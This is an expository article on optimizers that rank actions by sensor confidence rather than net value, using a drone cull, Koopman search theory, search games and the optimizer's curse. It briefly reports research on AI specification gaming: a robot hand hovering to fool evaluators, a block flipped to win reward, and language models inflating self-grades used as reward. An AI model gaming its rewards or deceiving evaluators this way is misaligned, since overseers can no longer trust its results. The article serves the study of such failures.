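# Optimizers that act where their sensors are most confident rather than where action is appropriate

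## What it means to act on confidence instead of value

An optimizer that acts where its sensors are most confident ranks its options by how likely it is to detect or confirm something, so it favours the places, people and moments that are easiest to observe. If acting there also does the most damage, the system can cause serious harm even while it reads its sensors correctly and meets its target. The drunkard in the old joke makes a similar mistake when he looks for his keys under the streetlight because the light is better there, but he wastes only his own time. The pattern has no settled name, though search theorists, economists, machine-learning researchers and people who investigate deployed systems have each described parts of it.

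*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) strictly defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective stored inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle but runs no search, so the optimizer is the person who looked through possible designs and chose the cap. *Embedded Agency* (2019) uses a looser definition, which covers any algorithm that can naturally be read as doing significant computational work to find something that scores highly. The looser definition is enough here, because the birds in the example below fare the same whether a drone's flight planner searches in the air or a training process did the searching months earlier and left behind a network that heads for the same spots.

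A sensor is anything that turns the state of the world into a reading the system can use, such as a camera with image-recognition software or a database of tax returns. Confidence is a probability attached to a claim, but the word can refer to several different probabilities. Detectability is the chance that a sensor finds a thing if it is present. Detection probability is the chance that the thing is present and the sensor finds it. If a bird is present on 80% of a drone's passes, and the camera picks it out on 90% of those, its detectability is 0.9 and its detection probability is 0.72. Confirmation probability is the chance that the system's sensors will register its action as a success. This may be lower still, say 0.70, because the drone can shoot at the bird and miss.

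A proxy objective is the measurable quantity a system maximizes in place of what its designers want. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm whose designers wanted it to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. They rewarded it for the height of the red block's underside, and it flipped the block over instead of stacking it.

Harm means only the damage that an action causes and the objective omits. *Counterfactual harm* (2022), a formal treatment of the idea, separates losses caused by an investor's automated assistant from losses caused by market swings. Similarly, if a storm would have wrecked a nest anyway, little of that loss is due to the drone.

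### One cull, two places

Suppose a conservation agency sends a drone to cull an invasive bird and values each confirmed cull at 10. The drone can work over a colony that the invasive bird shares with a protected species. The birds there sit close together in plain view, so the confirmation probability is 0.95, but shooting into the colony does harm of 8 on the same scale. The drone can instead work over open ground, where the invasive birds are scattered, the confirmation probability is 0.70, and the harm is only 1.

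| Where the drone acts | Confirmation probability | Expected benefit | Harm | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colony | 0.95 | 9.5 | 8 | 1.5 |
| Open ground | 0.70 | 7 | 1 | 6 |

A drone that maximizes confirmation flies to the colony, although open ground is worth four times as much. Over a hundred flights, it will report about 95 culls, compared with 70 under the better policy, but the harm will be 800 instead of 100. An operator who sees only the number of culls will think the drone is doing well, because the detector worked and the culls are real.

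In general, write B for the worth of a confirmed success, c(a) for the confirmation probability of an action a, and H(a) for its expected harm. The value of the action is then

V(a) = B·c(a) − H(a).

This treats a confirmed cull as a real one and an unconfirmed cull as worth nothing, which is crude but keeps the arithmetic honest. Take two actions x and y, with c(x) greater than c(y). Ranking by confidence always picks x. Ranking by value picks y whenever

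B·[c(x) − c(y)] < H(x) − H(y),

that is, whenever the gain in B·c is smaller than the extra harm. For the drone the gain is 10 × 0.25 = 2.5 and the extra harm is 7, so the rankings part. They would agree again if a cull were worth more than 28, since 28 × 0.25 = 7. An agency facing a truly ruinous invader might therefore be right to send its drone into the colony. Acting where confidence is highest is a mistake only relative to what success is worth and what the action damages.

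Suppose the agency, alarmed by the deaths of protected birds, forbids any shot below a confidence of 0.9 as a safety measure. This excludes open ground, at 0.70, and leaves only the colony, at 0.95. Any threshold above 0.70 and up to 0.95 has the same effect. A lower threshold changes nothing for a drone that ranks by confidence, and a higher one stops it from shooting at all. The 0.9 threshold also worsens the choice made by a drone that ranks by net value, because it removes the option worth 6 and leaves one worth 1.5. If the harm at the colony had been 12, the only permitted shot would have been worse than not shooting.

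Confidence thresholds work well when the harm comes from being wrong. If a failed shot does harm L and a successful one brings benefit B and does no harm, the value of shooting with confidence c is B·c − L·(1 − c). This rises with c, so the surest shot is also the best one, and shooting is better than staying home exactly when c exceeds L/(B + L). With B at 10 and L at 90, the threshold is 0.9. Over the colony, though, the damage comes from successful shots, because the drone hits the right bird in the wrong place, and greater certainty about the bird doesn't make the place any better.

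### The two conditions

The failure occurs only when the objective omits harm and harm is greater where observation is easier. The increase in harm must exceed the increase in B·c, as in the inequality above.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who values several attributes of the world, limited resources that force trade-offs among them, and a robot whose objective mentions only some of them. The paper proves that if the robot's optimization settles on a fixed state, every unmentioned attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little, use the freed resources on something its objective does mention, and score higher, so it would not have settled there. The drone's objective also leaves out the protected birds, but a cull involves no shared budget of this kind, and score and damage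 at the colony are linked through visibility instead. The theorem is good evidence that an omitted value has no protection once such a link exists, but it doesn't show whether visibility and harm are linked in a given case.

Giving harm too little weight can have the same result as leaving it out. If the drone's objective subtracts only a fraction w of the true harm, the drone still prefers the colony whenever 7w is less than 2.5, or w is below about 0.36. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026), which builds on Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's framework, finds conditions under which an agent's top-rated state can be the one humans rate lowest, even when the agent's objective includes all the attributes humans care about.

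Settled routines are one reason to expect harm to rise with ease of observation, though whether it does is an empirical question. *Dynamic predictability and activity-location contexts in human mobility* (Poudyal, Pacheco and colleagues, 2024) uses check-ins from three location-sharing services to compute, for each hour of the week, an upper bound on how often an ideal algorithm could guess where a person is. The bound ranged from 50% to 85%, peaking around four or five in the morning and falling to its lowest around midday. People are easiest to locate when they are home in bed, and many of them have their families there too. Real systems are much less accurate than this bound, and the same paper reports that current predictive models reach only 10% to 15% on similar data. But for a system choosing when to act, the ordering of the hours matters more than the exact percentages.

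The same problem occurs in fishing, with more direct evidence of damage. Some species migrate from a wide area to spawn in dense gatherings at specific sites and predictable times, which makes them much easier to catch. *The importance of spawning behavior* (Biggs, Heyman and colleagues, 2021) compared 28 stocks in the U.S. Gulf of Mexico and found that spawning behaviour helped identify the historically overfished species, beyond what traits such as growth rate and lifespan could explain. It also cites earlier work linking short, predictable spawning seasons to the fastest and most severe declines. The comparison is correlational, and some of its scores rest on expert judgement. Still, the situation is close to the drone's, because a boat can be surest of its catch when the stock is reproducing.

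Larger groups are also easier to see from far away. *Monitoring Winter and Summer Abundance of Cetaceans in the Pelagos Sanctuary* explains that analysts of aerial surveys routinely correct for this, although the survey's own winter counts of striped dolphins did not show the usual bias. Even when a group is detected, some of its members can be missed. *Accounting for imperfect detection of groups and individuals when estimating abundance* reports that aerial surveys of great blue heron colonies found 72% of the nests that observers on the ground found. The drone is therefore drawn to a colony from a distance, and once there it may miss more than a quarter of the nests it is about to disturb.

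*The Surveillance Gap* reports that people who depend on public benefits have to disclose details of their lives and accept official monitoring much more often than richer people, who can pay for privacy. If they are also the least able to absorb a wrongful penalty, then the most visible people are also the ones most harmed by errors. But the article is mainly about undocumented immigrants, day labourers and homeless people who go unseen by institutions that might help them, so one cannot assume that the most vulnerable people are always the most visible.

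The condition does not hold in many other cases. If the protected birds nested in thick reeds, away from the invaders, harm would be highest where the camera sees least, and a drone seeking confirmation would avoid them by luck. If only invasive birds lived in the colony, the colony would be the right place to go by every measure. If harm were the same everywhere, ranking by confidence and ranking by value would produce the same order.

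### Mistaken confidence, tampering and ordinary side effects

This failure differs from sensor overconfidence because it can occur even when the detector is perfectly calibrated. A detector is well calibrated when its scores match how often it is right. In the example from *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a prediction scored at 0.8 is correct about 80% of the time. Calibration often breaks down when a detector moves to a setting unlike its training data, and *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) reports findings that neural object detectors are miscalibrated even within their training domain. If the true confirmation probability at the colony were 0.60 and the drone's software put it at 0.95, correcting the number would solve the problem by sending the drone to open ground, where the probability is 0.70. In the original example, 0.95 is the correct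 probability, so a perfectly calibrated drone would still go to the colony.

Even a well-founded confidence score for one object also carries no information about its surroundings. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) points out that object detectors give no explicit estimate of uncertainty for areas outside their own predictions, so a system can wrongly treat "no object" as "safe". For example, a detector can correctly assign 0.95 to the invasive bird while providing no information about the nest beside it.

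Acting on confidence also differs from sensor tampering. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) defines measurement tampering as an AI system's manipulation of several measurements to create the illusion of good results instead of achieving the desired outcome. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) draws the distinction mathematically. An action is task-focused if it affects observations only by changing the state of the world, whereas tampering acts on the observation directly. By that standard, the drone's trip to the colony is task-focused, because the drone gets a clearer reading by going where the birds are, and it does kill them. Playing old footage of a cull into its own camera feed would be tampering.

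Africa and Ting also ran an experiment that shows both overconfidence and tampering. They trained two small language models on tasks that included summarizing news articles, and had the models grade their own work. When the self-assigned grade served as the reward, grades on summarization exceeded actual quality by about 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1. When an outside score set the reward instead, the models' grades for their own work were still about 0.55 too high. Much of the inflation was therefore overconfidence, and the rest came from the models' control over the reward. The models had around eight billion parameters or fewer, so the effects may differ in size in larger models.

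The boundary is not always clear. Krakovna and colleagues mention a simulated robot hand that learned to hover between the camera and an object so that human evaluators thought it had grasped the object. The hand's position is part of the state of the world, so on a literal reading of Africa and Ting's definition this is task-focused behaviour, even though it deceives the evaluator just as a forged reading would. The drone example avoids this ambiguity because the confirmed outcome and the real one are the same.

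With ordinary side effects, the objective also leaves out harm, but the harm isn't linked to observability. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) studies unsafe actions that computer-use agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on a user's machine, sometimes take on harmless requests with no attacker involved. It attributes these actions to instructions that only imperfectly capture what the user intends. Such damage can occur anywhere in a task, whether or not the spot is easy to observe. The difference can be measured by comparing an optimizer that ranks places by confidence with one that picks places at random. If harm is unrelated to visibility, the two do equal harm on average. If harm rises with visibility, the confidence-ranking optimizer does more, because the places with surer readings are also the places where acting does more damage.

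### Goodhart's law

This sounds like Goodhart's law, popularly worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The economist Charles Goodhart made the original remark about monetary policy in 1975. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as what happens when optimization causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. The paper distinguishes four kinds, and the drone fits none of them perfectly.

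Regressional Goodhart arises because selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for its error. In a simple model where the proxy equals the goal plus random noise, the highest-scoring option tends to be worth less than its score, but it is still the best choice because a higher score indicates a higher expected value. At the colony, the highest score indicates a lower expected value, because the gap between proxy and goal consists of harm rather than random noise.

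Extremal Goodhart comes closer. It occurs when optimization pushes into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds, as when wind speeds exceed what a gauge can measure properly. If the agency had tested its drone only over scattered sites where harm was always about 1, more confirmation would have meant more value at those sites, and the trouble would have begun when the drone found the colony. That case fits the definition almost exactly. But if harm had risen steeply with visibility at every site, there would have been no good relationship to break down, and the definition would not apply, even though the drone would have done the same damage.

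Causal Goodhart occurs when the optimizer's own intervention breaks the link between the proxy and the goal. Its simplest form is metric manipulation, such as a teacher changing students' grades. This category includes sensor tampering but not the drone. Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with different goals, as in the story of colonial India, where a bounty on dead cobras supposedly led people to breed them. The cull involves no such agent, but systems aimed at people often do. Those people may make the failure worse, because those with the means to move out of a sensor's view will do so, and those who cannot hide will make up more of what it detects.

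*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) comes closer to the mechanism because it drops the usual assumption that a proxy's error is independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi write the proxy as the goal plus a discrepancy. The drone fits that equation exactly, since B·c = V + H, where expected benefit (B·c) is the proxy, net value (V) is the goal, and harm (H) is the discrepancy. They show that when the goal and discrepancy both follow bell curves and the goal varies more, pushing the proxy ever higher keeps raising the goal, even as the correlation between proxy and goal falls to zero, and they call this the benign form.

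The drone falls outside that reassuring case. With bell curves, expected value falls as the proxy rises if harm increases by more than one unit for each unit of B·c, which requires harm to vary more than value does. Between open ground and the colony, harm rises by 7 while B·c rises by 2.5, a ratio of 2.8. Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a strong form, in which extreme discrepancies occur with small values of the goal and optimizing the proxy drives the goal to its minimum. Their results describe a proxy that can grow without limit, whereas a probability cannot exceed 1 and the drone's expected benefit cannot exceed 10. The relevant measurement for a real system is therefore how steeply harm rises over the range of confidence its sensors can reach.

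## What search theory says about maximizing detection

The drone had to choose one place for each flight, but most searchers can divide their effort among several. Clarkson (2020), in *Optimal Search in Discrete Locations*, traces the study of how best to do this to a research group that the US Navy set up in 1942 to locate enemy submarines and ships quickly. Its main contributor, the mathematician Bernard Koopman, worked out how to spread a fixed amount of effort to maximize the chance of finding a target. His solution can send a searcher first to a place that is easy to search even when the target is more likely to be somewhere else, which is right if finding the target is all that matters.

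### Koopman's problem

A searcher divides the search area into cells. The target is in cell i with probability pᵢ, the searcher spends effort xᵢ there, and αᵢ measures how easy the cell is to search. If the target is in cell i, the searcher finds it with probability 1 − exp(−αᵢxᵢ). This formula assumes that each small, equal amount of effort has the same chance of finding a target that is there but not yet found, so each additional unit of effort raises the probability of detection by less. One unit of effort finds the target 86% of the time if it is in a cell where α is 2, and 39% of the time if it is in a cell where α is 0.5.

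The expression 1 − exp(−αᵢxᵢ) is the cell's detectability, and multiplying it by pᵢ gives the detection probability. A searcher with total effort E therefore maximizes

Σ pᵢ(1 − exp(−αᵢxᵢ)), with Σ xᵢ = E and no xᵢ below zero.

*Search Games* (Hohzaki, 2016) gives Koopman's original version of the search problem, in which every cell is equally easy to search, so the searcher starts with the cell most likely to contain the target. The case of interest here is when ease of search, α, differs from cell to cell.

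Adding a little effort to cell i raises the total at the rate pᵢαᵢexp(−αᵢxᵢ). Suppose this rate were higher in one searched cell than in another. The searcher could then do better by moving some effort from the low-rate cell to the high-rate one. Under the best plan, the rate must therefore have the same value, λ, in every cell that gets any effort, and a cell whose starting rate pᵢαᵢ is below λ gets none. Since the rate in each cell only falls as effort accumulates, any plan that meets this condition is the best one overall. Solving for the effort gives

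xᵢ = (1/αᵢ) · ln(pᵢαᵢ/λ) if pᵢαᵢ is above λ, and xᵢ = 0 otherwise,

where λ takes whatever value makes the efforts add up to E.

The ease of search, α, appears in this formula twice. Inside the logarithm, a high α makes the cell attractive from the start. In the fraction in front, it reduces the effort the cell needs, because a searcher exhausts an easy cell quickly. The searcher therefore tends to search easy cells early, but doesn't necessarily spend most of the effort on them.

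A searcher can follow this rule continuously, always adding effort where the rate is currently highest. Hong (2022), in *On several properties of uniformly optimal search plans*, explains that this is appealing because if someone cuts the budget halfway through, the searcher will still have done the best possible with the effort spent. The US Coast Guard's search and rescue software is based on plans of this kind.

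### An easy cell and a likely cell

Suppose there are two cells and one unit of effort. The easy cell has an α of 2 and a 0.3 probability of containing the target. The hard cell has an α of 0.5 and a probability of 0.7. The starting rates are 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 and 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, so the search begins in the easy cell, although the target is more than twice as likely to be in the hard one.

The searcher puts all the effort into the easy cell until its rate drops to 0.35, the same as the hard cell's, which happens after 0.27 units. Keeping the two rates equal from then on takes four parts of effort in the hard cell for each part in the easy one. When the unit runs out, the easy cell has received 0.42 and the hard cell 0.58. The searcher finds the target with probability 34.7%.

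The share of effort this plan gives the easy cell depends on the budget. With less than 0.27 units, the searcher spends all of it there. With ten units, the easy cell gets only 22%. A searcher who is short of time or money will therefore concentrate on easy places more than a well-funded one with the same goal.

The drunkard under the streetlight goes by detectability alone, which is a mistake even if all he wants is to find his keys. Here, that would mean putting the whole unit into the easy cell and finding the target only 25.9% of the time. Going by probability alone, and putting the whole unit into the hard cell, would do slightly better, at 27.5%. Koopman's plan beats both because it accounts for both where the target is likely to be and how easy it is to find there.

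Now suppose a find is worth 10 and each unit of effort in the easy cell does harm of 4, whether or not the target turns up. As with the drone, net value is the expected benefit minus the harm. The first bit of effort in the easy cell is now worth 10 × 0.6 − 4 = 2 per unit. In the hard cell, even the last bit of a full unit of effort is worth 10 × 0.35 × exp(−0.5), or about 2.12 per unit. The best plan therefore puts all the effort in the hard cell.

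| Plan | Effort in the easy cell | Detection probability | Harm | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in the easy cell | 1 | 25.9% | 4.00 | −1.41 |
| Koopman's plan | 0.42 | 34.7% | 1.66 | 1.80 |
| Everything in the hard cell | 0 | 27.5% | 0 | 2.75 |

Net value rises by about half, from 1.80 to 2.75, while detection falls by seven percentage points. Anyone who judges the search by its success rate will see only the fall. If they then change the plan to restore that rate, they will send the searcher back to the easy cell.

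If harm is only 2 per unit of effort, the easy cell's share falls from 0.42 to about 0.17, and it reaches zero once harm exceeds about 3.9. With harm at 4, the easy cell is worth some effort if the searcher has more than about 1.1 units in total, because by then further effort in the hard cell is much less likely to find the target. But the easy cell should never get more than 0.20 units, however large the budget. Under Koopman's plan there is no such limit, and the searcher keeps adding effort to the easy cell for as long as the search goes on.

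### One look at a time

In many searches, effort comes in separate looks. Suppose a target is in one of several boxes. A look in box i takes time tᵢ and has detectability qᵢ, and the searcher wants to find the target as soon as possible on average. The best policy is always to look next in the box with the highest value of

p′ᵢqᵢ/tᵢ,

where p′ᵢ is the current probability that the target is in box i, given all the looks that have failed. This is the detection probability per unit of time. Several mathematicians proved the rule independently in the 1960s. Lidbetter (2025), in *A Review of Minimum Cost Box Searching Games*, presents an elegant graphical proof from 1965, but the quickest argument, which Clarkson credits to a 1983 work by Ross, swaps two neighbouring looks.

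Suppose a search plan has two consecutive looks in different boxes, A and B, which take times t_A and t_B. Let a and b be the probabilities that the looks in A and B, respectively, are the ones that find the target. Looking in A first saves t_B if A succeeds and wastes t_A if B does. A should therefore come first when a·t_B is greater than b·t_A, or equivalently when a/t_A is greater than b/t_B. Any plan that breaks this rule contains a pair of looks that the searcher could swap to reduce the expected search time.

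This rule favors places that are quick to search as well as places where the target is easy to detect, because halving the time a look takes has the same effect as doubling the detectability. But a failed look makes a box less worth searching again, especially if the target would have been easy to detect there. In one of Lidbetter's examples, two boxes are equally likely to contain the target and each has a detectability of one half. A failed look in the first lowers its probability from 1/2 to 1/3, so the next look should go to the second. If the first box had a detectability of 0.9, one failure would lower its probability to about 0.09.

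This limits the harm when there is a single target, but not when new ones keep arriving. A drone that finds invasive birds at the colony every morning never has the run of failures that would make it search elsewhere. Even with one target, a failed look lowers the chance that the next look will succeed, but not the damage that the next look will do.

Deadlines can strengthen the preference for quick places. If all looks take equally long, the rule of searching where the detection probability per unit of time is highest also gives the best chance of success before any deadline. If they take different amounts of time, the rule can fail. Clarkson describes a case with two boxes, one of which takes one unit of time to search and the other five. The rule starts with the slow box because its detection probability per unit of time is higher. If the deadline comes before five units are up, the searcher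 can't finish that look and would have done better searching the quick box.

Search theorists have also adapted the rule to account for more than search time. Clarkson describes a 2008 model by Kress and colleagues in which a sensor sometimes raises false alarms, which a team then has to check. The best policy adds the expected time wasted on false alarms in each box to that box's search time. In a 1962 model by Norris, delay is worse if the target is in some boxes than in others, and the searcher multiplies each box's score by how bad it is to leave a target there. Neither change accounts for the damage that a successful search does.

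### Other goals, other plans

*Search Models with Continuous Effort under Various Criteria* (Nakai, 1988) lists four standard goals for a searcher: maximize the chance of detection with a given amount of effort, minimize the effort needed to find the target, learn as much as possible about its location, or guess its location correctly when the search ends. Nakai cites simple examples from 1961 in which the best plans for detection, information and guessing all differ, so none is better than the others by every criterion.

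The last goal, whereabouts search, suits a searcher planning a later operation, such as a hostage rescue. The searcher succeeds either by finding the target or by correctly naming its location after failing to find it. Suppose the target is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and the searcher has two looks and a detectability of 0.6.

One look in each box finds the target 60% of the time. When both looks fail, the boxes are still equally likely, so the searcher's guess is right half the time. The overall chance of locating the target is therefore 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 80%. Two looks in the same box find the target only 42% of the time. But if both fail, the searcher names the other box, which is wrong only if the target was in the first box and both looks missed it. That happens with probability 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.08, so the searcher locates the target 92% of the time.

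*An Optimal Strategy for a Whereabouts Search* (Tognetti, 1968) proved that when areas are equally likely and equally detectable, a searcher with as many looks as areas should leave one area out. *Optimal Whereabouts Search* (Kadane, 1971) extended this to unequal boxes, showing that the best plan never searches the box the searcher will name if the search fails. This leaves an ordinary detection problem over the other boxes.

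Nakai proved the same result for effort that a searcher can divide freely, so it applies to the easy and hard cells above. The best whereabouts plan spends the whole unit in the easy cell and names the hard cell if the search finds nothing. It is right 95.9% of the time, compared with 86.9% for Koopman's plan followed by the best guess, but its harm is 4 instead of 1.66. Changing the goal from finding a thing to knowing where it is increases the harm in this case, because an easy place takes less effort to rule out. A new objective helps only if it takes account of the harm.

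Survivor search has another goal, which is to find the target alive. *Optimal Survivor Search with Multiple States* (Discenza and Stone, 1981) studies how to maximize the probability of doing this when the target, such as a person lost at sea or in the wilderness, moves and can change state during the search. Each state may affect how the target moves and how easy it is to detect.

A simplified case shows how this can reverse the order of a search. Suppose a missing sailor is equally likely to be in a raft to the north or in the water to the south. A one-hour look has a detectability of 0.8 for the raft and 0.6 for the swimmer, and there is time for one look in each place. The sequential rule starts with the raft. However, a sailor in the raft would survive both hours, while a swimmer would survive the first hour and have only an even chance of lasting until the second look. Starting with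 the raft finds the sailor alive 55% of the time, and starting with the water does so 70% of the time. The rescuers should therefore search the water first, even though that look is less likely to find the sailor, because a sailor in the raft would still be alive for the second look.

Iida's (1984) *Optimal Search and Stop in Continuous Search Process* comes closest to including a penalty for harm. In this model, finding the target in box i earns a reward Rᵢ, each unit of effort there costs cᵢ, and the searcher may give up at any time. Iida means cᵢ as the cost of searching, but it can also represent harm proportional to effort.

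Iida proves that, among the cells worth searching, the searcher should start with the one that has the highest pᵢαᵢ/cᵢ. The size of the reward doesn't affect this order, but it determines which cells the searcher abandons first. The cell with the highest reward is among the last to be abandoned. Suppose a unit of effort costs 1 in both the easy and the hard cell, and harm adds another 4 in the easy one. The easy cell's ratio drops from 0.6 to 0.12, below the hard cell's 0.35, so a plan that searches both cells now starts with the hard one.

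Iida's searcher can also decline to search, whereas Koopman's must spend the whole budget. If the searcher already knew that the target was in box i, finding it would cost cᵢ/αᵢ on average. If no box offers a reward greater than this cost, the search should never begin. But a search can be worth starting even when the first unit of spending returns less than it costs. In one of Iida's examples, that unit brings an expected reward of at most 0.98, yet the search is still worthwhile because a failure in the cheap box makes it more likely that the target is in the other one, where the reward is larger.

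When all the rewards are equal, Iida's policy reduces to the ordinary rule for finding the target at the lowest expected cost. If those costs leave out harm, the searcher again chooses where to look without accounting for it.

### Believed and actual chances of success

The 34.7% detection probability for Koopman's plan is an average over the searcher's beliefs about where the target might be. The plan finds the target 56.4% of the time if it is in the easy cell, but only 25.3% of the time if it is in the hard cell. Hong (2025), in *On the true detection probability of the uniformly optimal search plan*, calls the average the subjective detection probability and the probability for the target's actual location the true detection probability.

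Hong proves that, under mild conditions, for any plan that is best for a searcher's beliefs, some other set of beliefs would have led to a plan with a higher true detection probability at every moment. For example, if the target is in the hard cell, a searcher who had given that cell a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.7 would have spent the whole unit there and raised the true detection probability from 25.3% to 39.3%. This is only a limited criticism of search theory, because the theorem offers no way to choose the better beliefs in advance, since they depend on where the target is.

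Hong (2026), in *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability*, concludes that the problem of maximizing the true detection probability is unsolvable. The only plan that would maximize it puts all the effort where the target is, which requires already knowing the target's location.

The 2026 paper also gives an example of how far the two probabilities can diverge. Two cells are equally easy to search, with an α of 1, and the searcher assigns a probability of 2/3 to the first, where the target actually is. With two units of effort, the standard plan has a subjective detection probability of 65.3%, and a rival plan that puts more effort into the first cell has 63.2%. The true probabilities are 74.0% for the standard plan and 81.6% for the rival. The rival does better by luck, because the target happens to be in the first cell. Had the target been in the second,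 the rival would have found it only 26.4% of the time, compared with 48.0% for the standard plan.

Hong proves that the gap closes as the search continues, with both probabilities approaching one, provided that the searcher did not rule out the target's real location at the start and that unlimited effort there would be certain to find it. This helps little when effort is limited, which is also when the searcher concentrates on easy places.

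Records of past searches can mislead for a related reason. If a searcher uses Koopman's plan on many separate targets, 30% of which lie in easy cells, about 49% of the finds will come from easy cells. Someone who used those finds to estimate where targets are would overestimate the share in easy cells, and a plan based on that estimate would favor those cells even more. Better statistics could correct the estimate, but not the original preference for easy cells, which came from accurate beliefs.

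### Targets that hide

All of this assumes that the target doesn't respond to the search. But a submarine or a smuggler will try to work out where the searcher will look. Search theorists treat this case as a game in which the hider picks a place and the searcher picks a plan, each knowing how easy every place is to search.

Nakai solves the game for a searcher with a fixed amount of effort who wants to maximize the chance of detection. The hider should choose each cell with probability proportional to 1/α, and the searcher should divide the effort in the same proportions. In the two-cell example, that means 20% for the easy cell and 80% for the hard one. The searcher then finds the hider 33.0% of the time, whichever cell the hider picks.

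If the searcher used Koopman's plan instead, with 0.42 units in the easy cell, a hider who learned of it would move to the hard cell and cut the detection probability to 25.3%. The 20–80 split protects against this. Against an ordinary target with the original probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, it also succeeds 33.0% of the time, only 1.7 percentage points below Koopman's plan. It reduces harm from 1.66 to 0.80 as well, although harm is not part of the game.

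Similar logic applies to games in which the searcher checks one box at a time. *Computing Optimal Strategies for a Search Game in Discrete Locations* (2023) explains that a hider who wants to delay detection prefers boxes with a long search time tᵢ and a low probability qᵢ that a search finds a hider who is there. A natural strategy for the hider is to choose each box with probability proportional to tᵢ/qᵢ, which makes every box equally attractive to the searcher at the start.

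The natural strategy is not always the hider's best. In Lidbetter's example, one box has a detectability of 1/2, the other has 15/16, and each look takes one unit of time. The natural strategy puts the hider in the harder box about 65% of the time. Every search plan that is a best response to it takes at least 2.53 units of time on average to find a hider in the harder box, but at most 2.33 to find one in the easier box. The hider therefore gains by choosing the harder box more often.

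*A Classical Search Game in Discrete Locations* (Clarkson, Lin and Glazebrook, 2021) proves that the best hiding strategy uses every box some of the time, even the easy ones. If the hider never used a box, the searcher would have no reason to look there, and the hider could then use it without being found. The best search strategy picks at random among a few fixed sequences of looks and makes the expected time to detection the same for every box.

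*Hide-and-Seek Game with Capacitated Locations and Imperfect Detection* (2023) considers a hider with many items and places that can each hold only a limited number. In general, the searcher should inspect places in proportion to how hard they are to search, but a hard place may have room for too few items to be worth visiting.

A searcher who cares only about detection should put more effort into places where targets are hard to detect if the hider is capable. Easy places are most attractive when targets can't hide or don't know that anyone is looking, as with birds in a colony or most people asleep at home.

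Hiders also complicate the case for avoiding harmful places. Once harm counted, the best plan was to put all the search effort into the hard cell, but that plan assumed the target would stay where it was. If a hider learned that the searcher never entered the easy cell, the hider would move there and the detection probability would fall to zero. The searcher may have to sometimes search the easy cell and accept part of the harm, or accept that the hider will sometimes get away.

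Search theory can be used to find the plan that best serves a stated goal. When the target doesn't respond and only detection counts, putting 0.42 units in the easy cell is correct, and more computing power wouldn't change the answer. The plan is flawed because its objective gives no weight to the harm. To correct it, someone has to supply the figure for harm, 4 per unit of effort, which can't be derived from search theory.

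## Formal models of agents that choose what they can be sure of

A searcher can do damage if its plan has no figure for harm. Even when the plan includes all the relevant figures, an agent can choose badly if it ranks its options by how sure it is of a good result rather than by how good the result is likely to be. Decision analysts more often warn about the opposite mistake, trusting whichever option has the highest estimate.

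### Choosing among noisy estimates

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that decision-makers who always pick the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, even if each estimate is right on average. Suppose three options are all worth zero and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so on average the chooser expects 0.85 and gets zero. With ten options, the average disappointment is 1.54.

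Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) gives a short proof of the curse. The chosen option has an estimate at least as high as that of the truly best option, and a true value no higher. Its overestimate is therefore at least as large as the best option's, which averages zero. Differences between the options' true values weaken the curse, though less than Smith and Winkler first reported. If the true values of three options lie one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is 0.54. Their original paper gave 0.22 because of a simulation error, which they corrected in 2007.

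The optimizer's curse favours options with noisy estimates, because a noisier estimate is more likely to be far too high. If ten options are all worth zero, and the estimation errors have a standard deviation of 0.25 for five of them and 3 for the other five, one of the noisier five has the highest estimate about 95% of the time.

An agent that maximizes its chance of clearing a bar tends to have the reverse bias. Suppose option A has a mean value of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.25, option B has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 3, and anything above 0.5 counts as a success. If the values follow bell curves, the chance of success is

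Φ((μ − t)/σ),

where μ is the mean, σ the standard deviation, t the bar, and Φ the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. A is two standard deviations above the bar and B only 0.83.

| Option | Mean | Standard deviation | Chance of clearing 0.5 | Mean minus one standard deviation | Average gain above the bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 0.80 | 0 | 2.84 |

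The agent picks A, although A's expected value is only a third of B's. In the last column, a result below the bar scores zero, and any other result scores the amount by which it exceeds the bar. B's score on this measure is more than five times A's.

This rule is used in Bayesian optimization, which looks for the best setting of something when each test takes a lot of time or money. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) traces the rule to work by Kushner in 1964 and describes its drawback, which is that it prefers a nearly certain but tiny improvement to a larger, less certain one. In the example, the rule picks A when the bar is below about 0.82 and B when it is higher. *Greed is Good* (2019) explains that uncertainty counts against an option only when its mean is already above the bar, which is why users of the rule usually set a higher target. The preference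 for more certain options therefore comes from setting the bar too low. With a bar of 4, B succeeds 37% of the time and A almost never does.

Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty has the same effect as setting a low bar. With a penalty of one standard deviation, A scores 0.75 and B scores 0, so the rule still picks A, as it does for any penalty above about 0.73 standard deviations. Some developers train language models with penalties of this kind. Ben-Haim reaches a similar rule without using probabilities. He asks how wrong each estimate could be before the result falls below what the chooser requires. A's estimate could be off by 2 times its spread, and B's by 0.83 times its spread.

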